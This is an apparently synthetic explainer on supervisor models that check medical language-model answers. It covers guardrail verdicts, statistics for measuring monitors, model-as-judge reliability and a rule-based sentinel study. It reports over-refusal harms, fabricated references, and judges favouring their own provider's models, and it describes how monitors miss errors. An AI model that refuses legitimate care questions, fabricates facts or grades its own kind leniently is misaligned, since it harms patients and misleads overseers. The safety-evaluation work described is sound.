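# Supervisor models for large language models in healthcare and other high-stakes fields

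## What is a supervisor model, and why would a medical language model need one?

A supervisor model is a second computer system that checks what a language model is about to tell a user, or do on the user's behalf, and can change the outcome. Interest in such systems has grown in medicine because language models now answer patients' questions, draft entries in medical records and book appointments, and some of what they produce could hurt someone.

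Suppose a woman has stage 3 chronic kidney disease, a moderate loss of kidney function, and takes an ACE inhibitor for her blood pressure. She asks the assistant in her clinic's app whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The primary model (the language model that writes the answer) drafts a friendly reply saying she can take 400 mg up to three times a day, with food. A healthy adult could follow that advice, but it is dangerous for her because ibuprofen can reduce blood flow through her already impaired kidneys. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same drug and dose to argue that checking the words alone cannot show whether such a reply is safe, because that depends on the patient's record.

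Before the reply reaches her, the supervisor compares it with that record and returns one of four verdicts. "Allow" would be right if her kidneys were healthy. "Repair" sends the draft back with a description of the fault, and the primary model rewrites it to advise her to avoid ibuprofen and speak to a pharmacist. "Block" withholds the draft and shows a fixed message instead. "Escalate" passes the case to a clinician, which is known as a handoff. This would be right if she had added that she had hardly passed urine since yesterday, because rewording the painkiller advice would not deal with that symptom. Other developers use different names for similar verdicts. In *ClinGuard* (2026), Wu, Nagori and colleagues call them approve, revise, veto and escalate.

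A supervisor is a guardrail that can control a model's output. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. Engineers often call a supervisor a critic when it scores a draft or describes the draft's faults so that a model can rewrite it.

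### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then tune it to follow instructions and match human preferences. As the model writes, no separate step checks the finished sentence against the patient's blood results. If her record is in the prompt, it shifts the probabilities, as any other text would. If it is missing, the most likely answer to a question about ibuprofen is one that suits people with working kidneys, since most people who ask have them.

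Newer models reason at length before they reply and can search for sources. This helps, but they still make errors. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six public chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease in June and July 2026. Five clinicians, who did not know which chatbot wrote each answer, judged 30 of the 252 answers (12%) potentially unsafe. The chatbots saw no patient record and answered each question once, so 12% is not the rate to expect from an assistant that can read the patient's chart. Yu and colleagues also warn that fluent, supportive language can make clinically unverified advice seem more credible than is warranted.

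Fine-tuning a model on medical data, meaning training it further on medical texts or dialogues, may change the kinds of risk in its answers without reducing the overall risk. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared three small general models with three medical counterparts on 200 real patient questions. Three language models, used as judges in place of human raters, scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how badly a patient could be harmed by acting on it. All six models averaged between 1.24 and 1.43, but the mix of risks differed. Two medical models with extra training on biomedical text mentioned high-risk drugs less often but made more severe unhedged claims. The third, tuned on clinical instructions, toned down its dosing advice without becoming more overconfident. The judges agreed poorly on high-risk drugs and overconfidence, so the finding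 about the first two medical models is less certain, and all the models tested are old by the standards of late 2026.

Doshi also found that, across 300 answers, the severity of risky language had almost no correlation (−0.065) with an automatic measure of factual error. An answer can match the reference facts and still push a patient towards something harmful, so a supervisor that only checks facts would miss some unsafe answers.

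### The kinds of medical failure

The most urgent failure is missing an emergency. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) measures two forms of this failure: missed red flags, when the model fails to notice or probe a warning sign during the conversation, and undertriage, when it fails to send a patient in a life-threatening crisis to emergency or urgent care. Models that act for patients can also fail to check for urgency at all. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through 1,200 simulated conversations and found that they often carried out administrative requests, such as bookings, without clinical screening. Pass rates for triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest.

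The next kind of error is a wrong drug or dose, as in the ibuprofen reply. Khosravi and colleagues give a harder case, in which a penicillin allergy makes a cephalosporin, a related antibiotic, risky. A checker that looks only for the drug's own name among the patient's allergies will miss this risk.

Models also invent facts. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18% and 50% of the references ChatGPT-5.2 supplied were fabricated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Models can also invent clinical findings when they interpret images. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a guardrail model built for medicine, gives the example of a model that reported free air on a CT scan when the image did not support the claim.

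Advice can be correct and still go beyond the system's role. Vatanparvar and colleagues allow any user to receive general health information, but they require professional oversight for personal clinical judgment and reserve definitive diagnosis for licensed clinicians. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a checking system for patient-facing answers, defines safety violations to include diagnosing and prescribing without proper context. The limits of the system's role depend on the country, the institution and the product, so two supervisors can classify the same sentence differently without either making a medical error.

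The last kind, omission, may do the most damage. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases. Omissions, such as failing to suggest a critical test, made up 77% of the severe errors. The best of these 2025 models were still safer than the generalist physicians in the comparison. Omissions are difficult for a supervisor to catch because it has no bad sentence to flag and must work out what the draft should have included.

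Wu and Nateghi Haredasht's group also scored a hypothetical adviser that only recommended reassurance. Its advice could have caused severe harm in about one case in 3.5, a higher rate than for any real model in the study. Withholding advice is not a safe default in medicine, so a supervisor that blocks too much can also cause harm.

### Where a check can sit, and what it can be made of

The earliest place to check is the user's question. *ECHO* (2026), a health assistant that can run on local hardware, first uses simple text patterns to screen each message for attempts to manipulate the system, explicit crisis (a medication word close to a self-harm word) and requests unrelated to health. This takes under a millisecond. A match stops the message before the language model runs, and in a crisis the patient sees their emergency contacts. A small classifier, a model trained only to sort messages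 into categories, then looks for dangerous questions that contain no explicit harmful language. These checks would not help the woman with the sore back, because her question is harmless and the danger is in the reply.

Most supervisors therefore check the draft answer. The LingSante model takes in the draft, any available context and the applicable criteria, then judges the draft safe or unsafe and gives a reason. It judges a draft unsafe when missing information leaves a serious concern unresolved, so it should not clear the ibuprofen if the woman's kidney results are missing. This caution leads to false alarms, which are safe outputs that a supervisor wrongly flags. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a similar error, in which a model overrated the risk of an anti-inflammatory gel for an 82-year-old woman with stage 3 kidney disease,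 although far less of the drug reaches the bloodstream from a gel than from a tablet.

When the primary model can act, a supervisor can check each action just before it is carried out. Unlike a wrong answer, which a reader can discard, a wrong entry in a record misleads everyone who later relies on it. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested six models that wrote radiology documentation in a simulated hospital system, over 1,638 runs. With ordinary access permissions only, 19.4% of runs ended with at least one serious error in the record. Fixed rules lowered that to 16.7%, a drop that could be due to chance, and rules plus a language-model checker lowered it to 13.2%. Roughly two thirds of the blocked actions would have done no harm. In this set-up the blocked model tried again, and the share of tasks it completed correctly did not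 detectably fall. If every block had gone to a radiologist instead, the false alarms would have taken up a good deal of the radiologist's day.

Reviewing conversations afterwards is too late to help the individual patient, but it can expose patterns that no single conversation reveals. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes organising this monitoring around the capabilities that many medical applications share.

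The simplest supervisor is a set of rules. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians settled four safety checks for mental-health chatbots, and anyone can recompute each verdict from a named rule and sixteen facts. The sentinel in ClinGuard also uses rules. Rules are quick and easy to audit, but they cover only what their writers foresaw. A small classifier, such as the one in ECHO, generalises better, but its verdicts come with less explanation. Meta's Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety filter, does similar classification with a fine-tuned language model. A full language model can check a draft against a whole record and give reasons, but its errors can be as fluent as those of the model it checks. Several specialist models can also divide the work, as in Polaris, a system for telephone calls with patients. LingSante combines specialist training with a single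 final model. Its developers trained six specialists, for instance in calculation and in reading images, and a separate teacher for the verdicts, then distilled them all into one model by training it to reproduce what the others had learned.

### A separate check or a better primary model?

The oldest argument for a separate check is redundancy, since two imperfect checks catch more errors together if they fail on different cases. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested this on faults that its researchers planted in the work of clinical agents. A rule-based checker caught 71% of them, a majority vote of model judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.29 × 0.13, or about 4%, of the faults, which is close to the 3% they actually missed. However, planted faults are tidier than natural ones, and when either check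 can raise the alarm, combining them increases false alarms as well as catches. Independence is also harder to achieve when the supervisor and the primary model are similar language models with similar training.

Another reason to use a supervisor is that it can specialise. The primary model has to be helpful, brief and kind as well as correct, while a supervisor can focus on checking one draft against a list of hazards. Khosravi and colleagues' guardrail, for example, checks each prescription for 17 categories of risk, from kidney function to caffeine, using a profile of 20 patient attributes.

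Vendors replace their models every few months, and a hospital that rents one usually cannot inspect or retrain it. Wu, Nagori and colleagues designed ClinGuard's checking layer to stay fixed while the model beneath it changes, so that the hospital can show regulators a stable set of controls. So far they have demonstrated the design on retrospective hospital data, not in live care. But a new primary model may make new mistakes that the fixed checks do not cover.

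The argument for improving the primary model instead is that a supervisor adds delay and false alarms, and sees the conversation only after the primary model has chosen which questions to ask. A better primary model might have asked the woman about her kidneys at the start. It would also leave fewer errors for any later check to find.

SafeMed-R1 (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical model, is a good example of this route. Its developers started from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Over two months, 160 physicians scored and corrected exam-style questions with written reasoning, and the developers kept the scores and edits so that an auditor can trace what the model learned from. They fine-tuned the model on this material and on cases in medical safety and ethics. They then applied reinforcement learning, using a scoring model that rewarded safer replies to about 10,000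 hostile or improper requests.

Exam accuracy rose only slightly, from 77.7% to 79.6%. On the developers' own tests, the medical safety score rose from 65.3 to 81.3 and the ethics score from 64.7 to 80.7. Fine-tuning accounted for most of both gains, and reinforcement learning added 2.7 points on safety and 0.7 on ethics. On a separate public test of harmful medical requests, where lower is better, the average score fell from 1.33 to 1.10. Senior clinicians and a pharmacist compared the model's answers to 30 written medication cases with those of junior doctors. They found no significant difference in correctness and rated the model higher on medication safety.

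The safety and ethics tests cover the same nine safety and eleven ethics topics as the training data, so the large gains partly reflect what the developers taught the model. The public test is better evidence, and the improvement there is modest. Ding and colleagues did not try the model in a working clinic. In the psychiatric intake study, training raised the overall safety score from 0.357 to 0.672, but the trained model still recommended a treatment unsafe for the particular patient in 0.8% of cases.

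## How can one tell whether a supervisor makes a system safer?

A supervisor makes a system safer if fewer people come to harm with it than without it. Developers can rarely observe this directly, so they count the bad answers the supervisor stops and the good ones it stops by mistake, though both counts are easy to misread.

### Sensitivity, false alarms and the base rate

Three rates matter. The base rate is the share of outputs that are unsafe before supervision. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that the supervisor catches. The false alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that it flags.

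Suppose a clinic's assistant writes 10,000 answers, 2% of them unsafe, and its supervisor flags 90% of the unsafe answers and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All answers | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms (about 27%) are right, so a clinician who reviews them will find nothing wrong almost three times out of four. This happens even though the false alarm rate is only 5%, because safe answers outnumber unsafe ones by 49 to 1.

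With a base rate *b*, a sensitivity *s* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are right is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). This share depends heavily on *b*. If researchers plant faults until half the answers in a test set are unsafe, 95% of this supervisor's alarms will be right. If a new primary model cuts the base rate to 0.2%, only 3.5% of the same supervisor's alarms will be right.

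In the example, the share of answers that reach users and are unsafe falls from 2% to 0.2% if something safe replaces every flagged answer. A rewrite that introduces a new mistake or a handoff that nobody responds to would reduce that gain. A test therefore has to check what the user finally received in each case.

Many supervisors produce a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which an answer counts as unsafe. A lower cut-off catches more unsafe answers but raises more false alarms, so a sensitivity figure means little without the false alarm rate. To compare supervisors across all cut-offs, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

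### What a small test can rule out

Suppose a developer tests the supervised system on 200 cases and finds no unsafe answers. If the true rate of unsafe answers is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^200, which is still about 5% when *p* is 1.5%. The usual two-sided 95% confidence interval for *p* extends from 0 to 1.8%. Even the unsupervised assistant in the example, which gives unsafe answers 2% of the time, would pass such a test about once in 57 attempts.

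A shortcut known as the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After *n* cases without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, mentions one that found no fabricated responses to 60 caregiver queries. That result is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to 5% under the same rule.

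To support a claim of fewer than 1 unsafe answer in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 cases with no failures. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases, and two raise it to about 63,000. The cases must also be independent and resemble real use. The NOHARM benchmark of Wu and colleagues now consists of 100 clinical cases and 1,000 variants of them, so it provides less evidence about rare failures than 1,100 independent cases would.

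Sensitivity is even harder to estimate because only unsafe answers count towards it. If 2% of answers are unsafe, a random sample of 500 contains about ten unsafe ones. A supervisor that catches nine of the ten could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. Evaluators can get more unsafe answers by planting errors, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

### Which errors to count

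Sensitivity counts all unsafe answers equally, so it can hide differences in how well supervisors catch the most dangerous ones. Suppose 20 of the 200 unsafe answers could kill or permanently injure someone. One supervisor catches all 20 of these and 160 of the others. Another catches 5 of the 20 and 175 of the others. Both have a sensitivity of 90%, but the second misses 15 of the most dangerous answers.

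In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) worked out a way to grade errors in AI-written summaries of consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly using GPT-4 to write notes from mock primary-care visits. Two doctors checked each sentence of the note against the transcript and each sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

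Their taxonomy starts with two kinds of error. A hallucination is a statement in the note that the transcript does not support. It can be a fabrication, a negation (the note denies a relevant fact), an unsupported claim about a cause, or a mixing of unrelated topics. An omission is a relevant detail missing from the note. The doctors sorted omissions by whether they concerned the current problem, the patient's background (including medicines and allergies), or the information and plan.

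An error is "major" if it could change the diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected, and "minor" otherwise. For major errors, Asgari and colleagues added a risk grade adapted from medical-device safety. The grade combines how often the error occurs (in bands from under 1% to over 90%) with how severe the consequences could be (from a minor injury to several deaths).

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and found that 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) had been omitted. They graded 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. This is true of an individual error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations, 286 to 84. The 1.47% and 3.45% rates are not directly comparable because they have different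 denominators. On average, each note had about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions.

These rates come from an old model and acted consultations, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose prompts they were improving. The averages also combine very different set-ups. When the model had to extract a list of facts before writing, major hallucinations rose to 25 in 25 notes, compared with 4 under a structured prompt. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, published hallucination rates run from 1.47% to 61.6%, so this study's overall rate is at the bottom of the range. The checklist also cites a review in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risks to patients.

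Omissions should be counted separately, partly because a supervisor can reduce hallucinations simply by making the answer shorter. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, a group of cooperating models had a lower hallucination rate than a single model (20.6% versus 33.6%) and also a lower omission rate (24.5% versus 38.5%), so it did not reduce hallucinations by leaving more out. Omissions also remain the main source of severe errors in the enlarged NOHARM benchmark, according to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026).

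Safety tests can reward omissions such as refusing to answer legitimate questions. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) describes an example from IatroBench, a benchmark that measures harm from withheld answers. A psychiatrist who asked how to safely reduce a medication dose received detailed guidance, while a patient with the same problem received a generic referral. A conventional safety evaluation may score that referral as suitably cautious.

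*CLINIC* (2025) tests for over-refusal with medically safe questions that contain alarming words, such as questions about killing bacteria or about opioids in palliative care. General benchmarks do the same outside medicine; OR-Bench, for example, reports a false rejection rate. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that most such benchmarks test each question on its own, so they cannot show whether a harmless change of wording would turn an answer into a refusal.

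The harm that refusals cause can be weighed against the harm they prevent. If the supervisor in the worked example blocks everything it flags, it withholds 490 good answers to stop 180 unsafe ones. If one in ten of those unsafe answers would have hurt someone, the supervisor prevents 18 injuries. It then does more harm than good if more than 18 of the 490 people (3.7%) come to similar harm because they got no answer.

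### Benchmarks, simulated patients, clinicians and live audits

A fixed benchmark has the same questions every time, so a developer can run it with and without the supervisor, or before and after an update, and attribute any difference in results to that change. It cannot be used to estimate the base rate in a real clinic, because its designers chose the cases. Its questions may also have leaked into the training data of the models being tested.

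Simulated patients can reveal failures that take several turns to develop, such as never asking about a warning sign. They also let researchers stage emergencies safely. The patient is usually another language model working from a script, as in the psychiatric intake study, but clinicians played the part in tests of Polaris. A simulation contains only the problems someone thought to include, and a scripted patient may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened real patient would.

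In a blinded review, clinicians grade answers without knowing which system wrote them or whether a supervisor intervened. This is the best available check on whether an individual answer is safe, but it is slow. For *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) budgeted an hour of physician time per case to prepare and check the grading criteria and grade one reply.

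Clinicians also disagree about whether a reply is acceptable. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and assessed whether the models' replies allowed for the missing information. Two independent clinicians rated the same 50 replies, and one accepted 52% while the other accepted 70%. Wu and colleagues also point out that reviewing samples cannot systematically detect rare but severe failures.

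Only an audit of live use can show how often the primary model errs with real patients and what people do with its answers. The audit has to include answers that the supervisor let through, because reviewing only the alarms cannot reveal a miss. Such an audit can still fail to find any misses when they are rare. In the worked example, a random sample of 500 of the 9,330 answers that passed would contain about one of the 20 misses on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none.

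An audit also lacks a comparison group unless the clinic creates one. The clinic can first record the supervisor's verdicts without acting on them, to see what the supervisor would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. To learn whether patients fare better with supervision, the clinic would have to randomly assign some conversations to supervision and others to none. Evidence from live use is still scarce. None of the 11 studies in the Alzheimer's review evaluated prospective clinical use.

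### HealthBench and the model judge

Because grading by clinicians is slow and expensive, researchers often use a model as the judge, as Doshi did. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that the conversations are simulated and have 48,562 grading criteria in total.

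For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria worth positive or negative points. The judge, originally GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and classifies the reply as meeting the criterion or not. A reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible points. A model's overall score is the average of its reply scores, limited to between 0 and 1.

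Suppose the rubric for the woman with the sore back awards 10 points for telling her to avoid ibuprofen, 5 for suggesting she see a pharmacist and 5 for asking about her other medicines. A reply that does only the last two scores 10/20, or 0.5, even though it omits the warning she most needs. A reply that does all three but also recommends a hundred times the right dose of paracetamol scores 1, the maximum, because no criterion covers paracetamol.

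OpenAI followed this in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own use of chatbots for care consultation, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations and rubrics, which went through several stages of checking. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reported that GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's clinician product outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access.

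JHealthBench-L adapts 79 of the original conversations to Japan. More than a third of the problems its reviewers corrected were defects in the original rubrics, including a criterion that deducted points for desirable first-aid advice. Simple translation caused further scoring errors. In a chest-pain case, the translated rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers, so none of 54 replies earned the points for advising the user to call an ambulance. When the rubric listed the Japanese number instead, 48 of the replies earned those points.

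### How far judges agree with clinicians

Raw agreement with physicians is a poor measure of a judge's accuracy when most of the verdicts are the same. Physicians marked 77% of HealthBench criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer macro F1, which is the average of two scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". Each score combines the share of the judge's calls for that verdict that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The judge that always answered "met" would have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

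Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, but DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite 0.79 for the same grader in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*. The model agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as agreement between physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases, mostly for reasons specific to the case. The physicians' specialty and general strictness explained very little of the disagreement.

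Newer judges do better. Hisada and colleagues tested nine grader configurations on 997 physician-labelled judgments. The best, an open model called Qwen3.8-27B, reached an F1 of 0.851, compared with 0.756 between two individual doctors. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because they were scored against labels in which the physicians had already reconciled their disagreements. In Chinese, *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports averages from 0.759 to 0.826 on 82,500 decisions, the highest from a judge trained for the task.

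A rubric's final score can miss a dangerous error even when agreement on individual criteria is high. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one medical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, into each of a set of model answers. They then measured how often the original outscored the altered version, counting ties as half. The result was 0.599 for HealthBench, which averages about eleven criteria per question, and close to 0.5, or chance, for HealthBench Professional, which averages about two. The most common outcome was a tie. Clinicians who checked a sample judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change diagnosis or treatment. The rubrics were particularly poor at catching wrong doses and thresholds, the errors on which clinicians agreed most.

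Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim against search results. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, this method flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong too, but nobody had verified them, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

Judges are worse at detecting omissions. DeLucia and colleagues asked three models to identify incomplete answers to patients, and the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Even with the models' help, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. When a judge and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. The models are old, and part of the reference standard came from GPT-4.1's grading, but results were no better on the part that clinicians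 had labelled directly.

Judges can also be lenient or partial. In Afrasyab's test of missing information, four judges accepted between 66% and 84% of the replies, while the clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. The judges also tended to favour models from their own provider, enough to change which model looked safest. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's rankings of clinical tools correlated negatively with those of specialists (−0.2), while Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlated moderately (0.467). In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), however, a jury of three models was consistently stricter than expert panels.

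Adding more judges has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at HealthBench items that a specialised grading model had got wrong. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. No panel of judges was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

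If the judge used to test a supervisor is a similar model, it will tend to approve the unsafe answers that the supervisor let through, and the measured sensitivity will be too high. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends keeping physicians as the main reference and validating a judge against them separately for each criterion, since a judge that recognises complete answers may still miss unsafe ones.

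## How well do fixed rules work as a supervisor?

A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same input, and an auditor can trace that verdict to the rule. Neither is reliably true of a model judge. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) placed a rule-based "sentinel" over five language models. When the sentinel could withhold an answer and refer the user to a clinician, at most 4% of what users would have received broke its rules. Whether that result is reassuring depends on what the rules check and how many answers the sentinel withheld.

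### From safety card to verdict

The sentinel assesses the medical content of an answer only indirectly, through a "safety card" that the primary model must fill in with each answer. The card is a short record in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with seven fields: the type of action the answer takes, the model's confidence, any missing required information, whether the model recommends escalation, the risks it identified, the tools it used, and the identifier of the patient those tools were used for. Action types run from A0 to A7 in order of clinical specificity. For example, A1 is asking for clarification, A2 is giving general education, A5 is advising the person to seek care, A6 is recommending treatment, and A7 is giving a diagnosis.

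The sentinel has 15 rules. One limits the number of repairs, and the other 14 belong to five "gates" that run in a fixed order. The schema gate checks that the card is readable and has all its fields. If the card fails this check, the later gates still run, so that one repair request can list every fault.

The authority gate keeps the model within its role. It forbids A6 and A7 answers to patients and requires A5 answers to contain one of 14 phrases that tell the person to seek care. It also searches the text for doses, prescribing language and firm diagnoses that do not fit the declared type of action.

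The completeness gate deals with missing or doubtful information. For example, a model must not recommend treatment if its card lists missing information. It must escalate when its confidence is low and the answer is at level A3 or above. If the inputs contradict each other, it must ask for clarification or escalate.

The tool gate contains the strictest rule. If the patient identifier in a tool call differs from the session's identifier, the sentinel blocks the answer without attempting a repair, because acting on the wrong patient may be irreversible. Language models are poor at detecting such mismatches. In *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, six models made 1.2 million tool calls, some of them on charts with altered patient details. GPT-4.1 flagged a header swapped in from another patient in 17.4% of runs, and it never flagged a one-digit change to the record number, which an exact comparison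 with the correct number would always catch.

The last gate, called metamorphic, compares the model's answers to two versions of the same case. For instance, if the second version leaves out information, the answer should not become more specific. This gate runs only when both versions exist, so it suits testing better than live conversation.

When an answer breaks several rules, block overrides escalate and escalate overrides repair. An answer that passes every gate goes to the user. For a repair, the sentinel sends the primary model the instructions attached to each broken rule, and the model tries again. After two failed attempts, the sentinel escalates the case.

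Suppose the primary model labels its ibuprofen reply to the woman with kidney disease as A2, general education. The reply contains a dose, so the authority gate flags the mismatch and returns the reply for repair. It would do the same for a reader with healthy kidneys, because none of the rules concern kidneys. If the model then deletes only the dose, a reply saying that ibuprofen with food usually helps a sore back could pass and still harm her. Khosravi and colleagues found that guardrails trained with patient profiles were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than guardrails trained in the same way without them.

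Several of the sentinel's rules also depend on the primary model's self-reports. The low-confidence rule cannot fire when the model reports high confidence in a wrong answer, and the missing-information rule cannot fire if the model did not detect that the woman's kidney results were missing.

### How many answers the sentinel withholds

Wu and colleagues tested three small open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the medical model Meditron 7B), Google's Gemma 4 E4B, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered two sets of 200 scenarios. The first set is synthetic and has 25 scenarios for each of eight categories of harm, such as missed emergencies, medication errors and attempts to manipulate the model. The second set comes from real hospital records in a research database.

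The researchers compared four set-ups: no supervisor, a sentinel that only blocks, a sentinel that can also ask for repairs, and a sentinel that adds "structured recovery prompts" to steer each repair towards a valid card. They scored the supervised set-ups with handoff on and off. Handoff replaced every blocked or escalated answer with a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider", but no clinician received the case. When handoff was off, the user got the model's answer anyway.

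The "deploy" violation rate is the share of cases in which the text the user would receive breaks a rule. A supervisor could score well on this measure by blocking everything, so the researchers also report a "strict" rate, which counts every blocked or escalated case as a violation too. On the synthetic set, with repairs and handoff on, Qwen 7B had a deploy rate of 3% and a strict rate of 79.5%, while Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 0% and 0.5%.

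The table shows deploy violation rates on the synthetic set, with repairs allowed in the supervised columns. The last column shows the number of answers withheld per 1,000 cases with handoff on, calculated from the share withheld.

| Primary model | No supervisor | Handoff on | Handoff off | Withheld per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 3.0% | 79.5% | 785 |
| Qwen 7B with recovery prompts | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 485 |
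| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 34.5% | 345 |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 115 |
| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 10 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5 |

If a clinician spent five minutes on each withheld answer, reviewing those from 1,000 cases would take about 65 hours with Qwen and 25 minutes with Sonnet. Recovery prompts would cut Qwen's total to about 40 hours. On the hospital-record set, without those prompts, the totals would be about 51 hours for Qwen and 75 minutes for Sonnet. Wu and colleagues consider escalation rates of 20% to 30% tolerable if staff are available, which would mean 17 to 25 hours of review per 1,000 cases. Qwen exceeded that range in every supervised set-up. However, the researchers chose scenarios likely to cause errors, so an ordinary clinic would probably hand off fewer cases.

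Recovery prompts did little for the better models and sometimes made them worse. On the hospital-record set, they raised the number of withheld Sonnet answers from 15 to 50 per 1,000, although Sonnet's deploy rate was already zero without them. The researchers still recommend including them in the standard configuration.

With handoff off, the differences between models are much larger. Sonnet's violation rate was 0% on the synthetic set and 1.5% on the hospital records, while Qwen's was 79.5% and 61%. Qwen's rate on the synthetic set is oddly higher than the 65% it had with no supervisor. Faulty repairs cannot fully explain this, because the rate was 82% when the sentinel only blocked answers. Qwen's handoff-off rates are identical to its strict rates, so they may count every answer that the sentinel would have withheld.

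### Why some answers resist repair

The researchers attribute the differences between models to the kinds of rule each one breaks. A repair requires a readable card. If the card is malformed, the sentinel cannot identify the type of action the model was attempting or the patient record it used, and a model that fails to produce a valid card the first time often fails again. An answer that breaks a role or tool rule usually comes with a readable card, so the sentinel can specify exactly what to change, such as a dose in an answer labelled as general education.

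The repair conversion rate is the share of repair attempts that end with an answer that passes all the rules and receives the verdict "allow". On the synthetic set, Qwen produced 88 malformed cards, and only 5 of its 103 repairs succeeded. Sonnet produced no malformed cards, and 21 of its 22 repairs succeeded.

Some repairs failed for reasons other than malformed cards. On the hospital-record set, Qwen broke authority rules 105 times and the card-format rule 33 times, and only 6 of its 64 repairs succeeded. Meditron had no malformed cards because a separate extractor built its cards, but only 44% of its repairs succeeded on one set and 18% on the other. Weaker models may also be worse at following even clear corrections.

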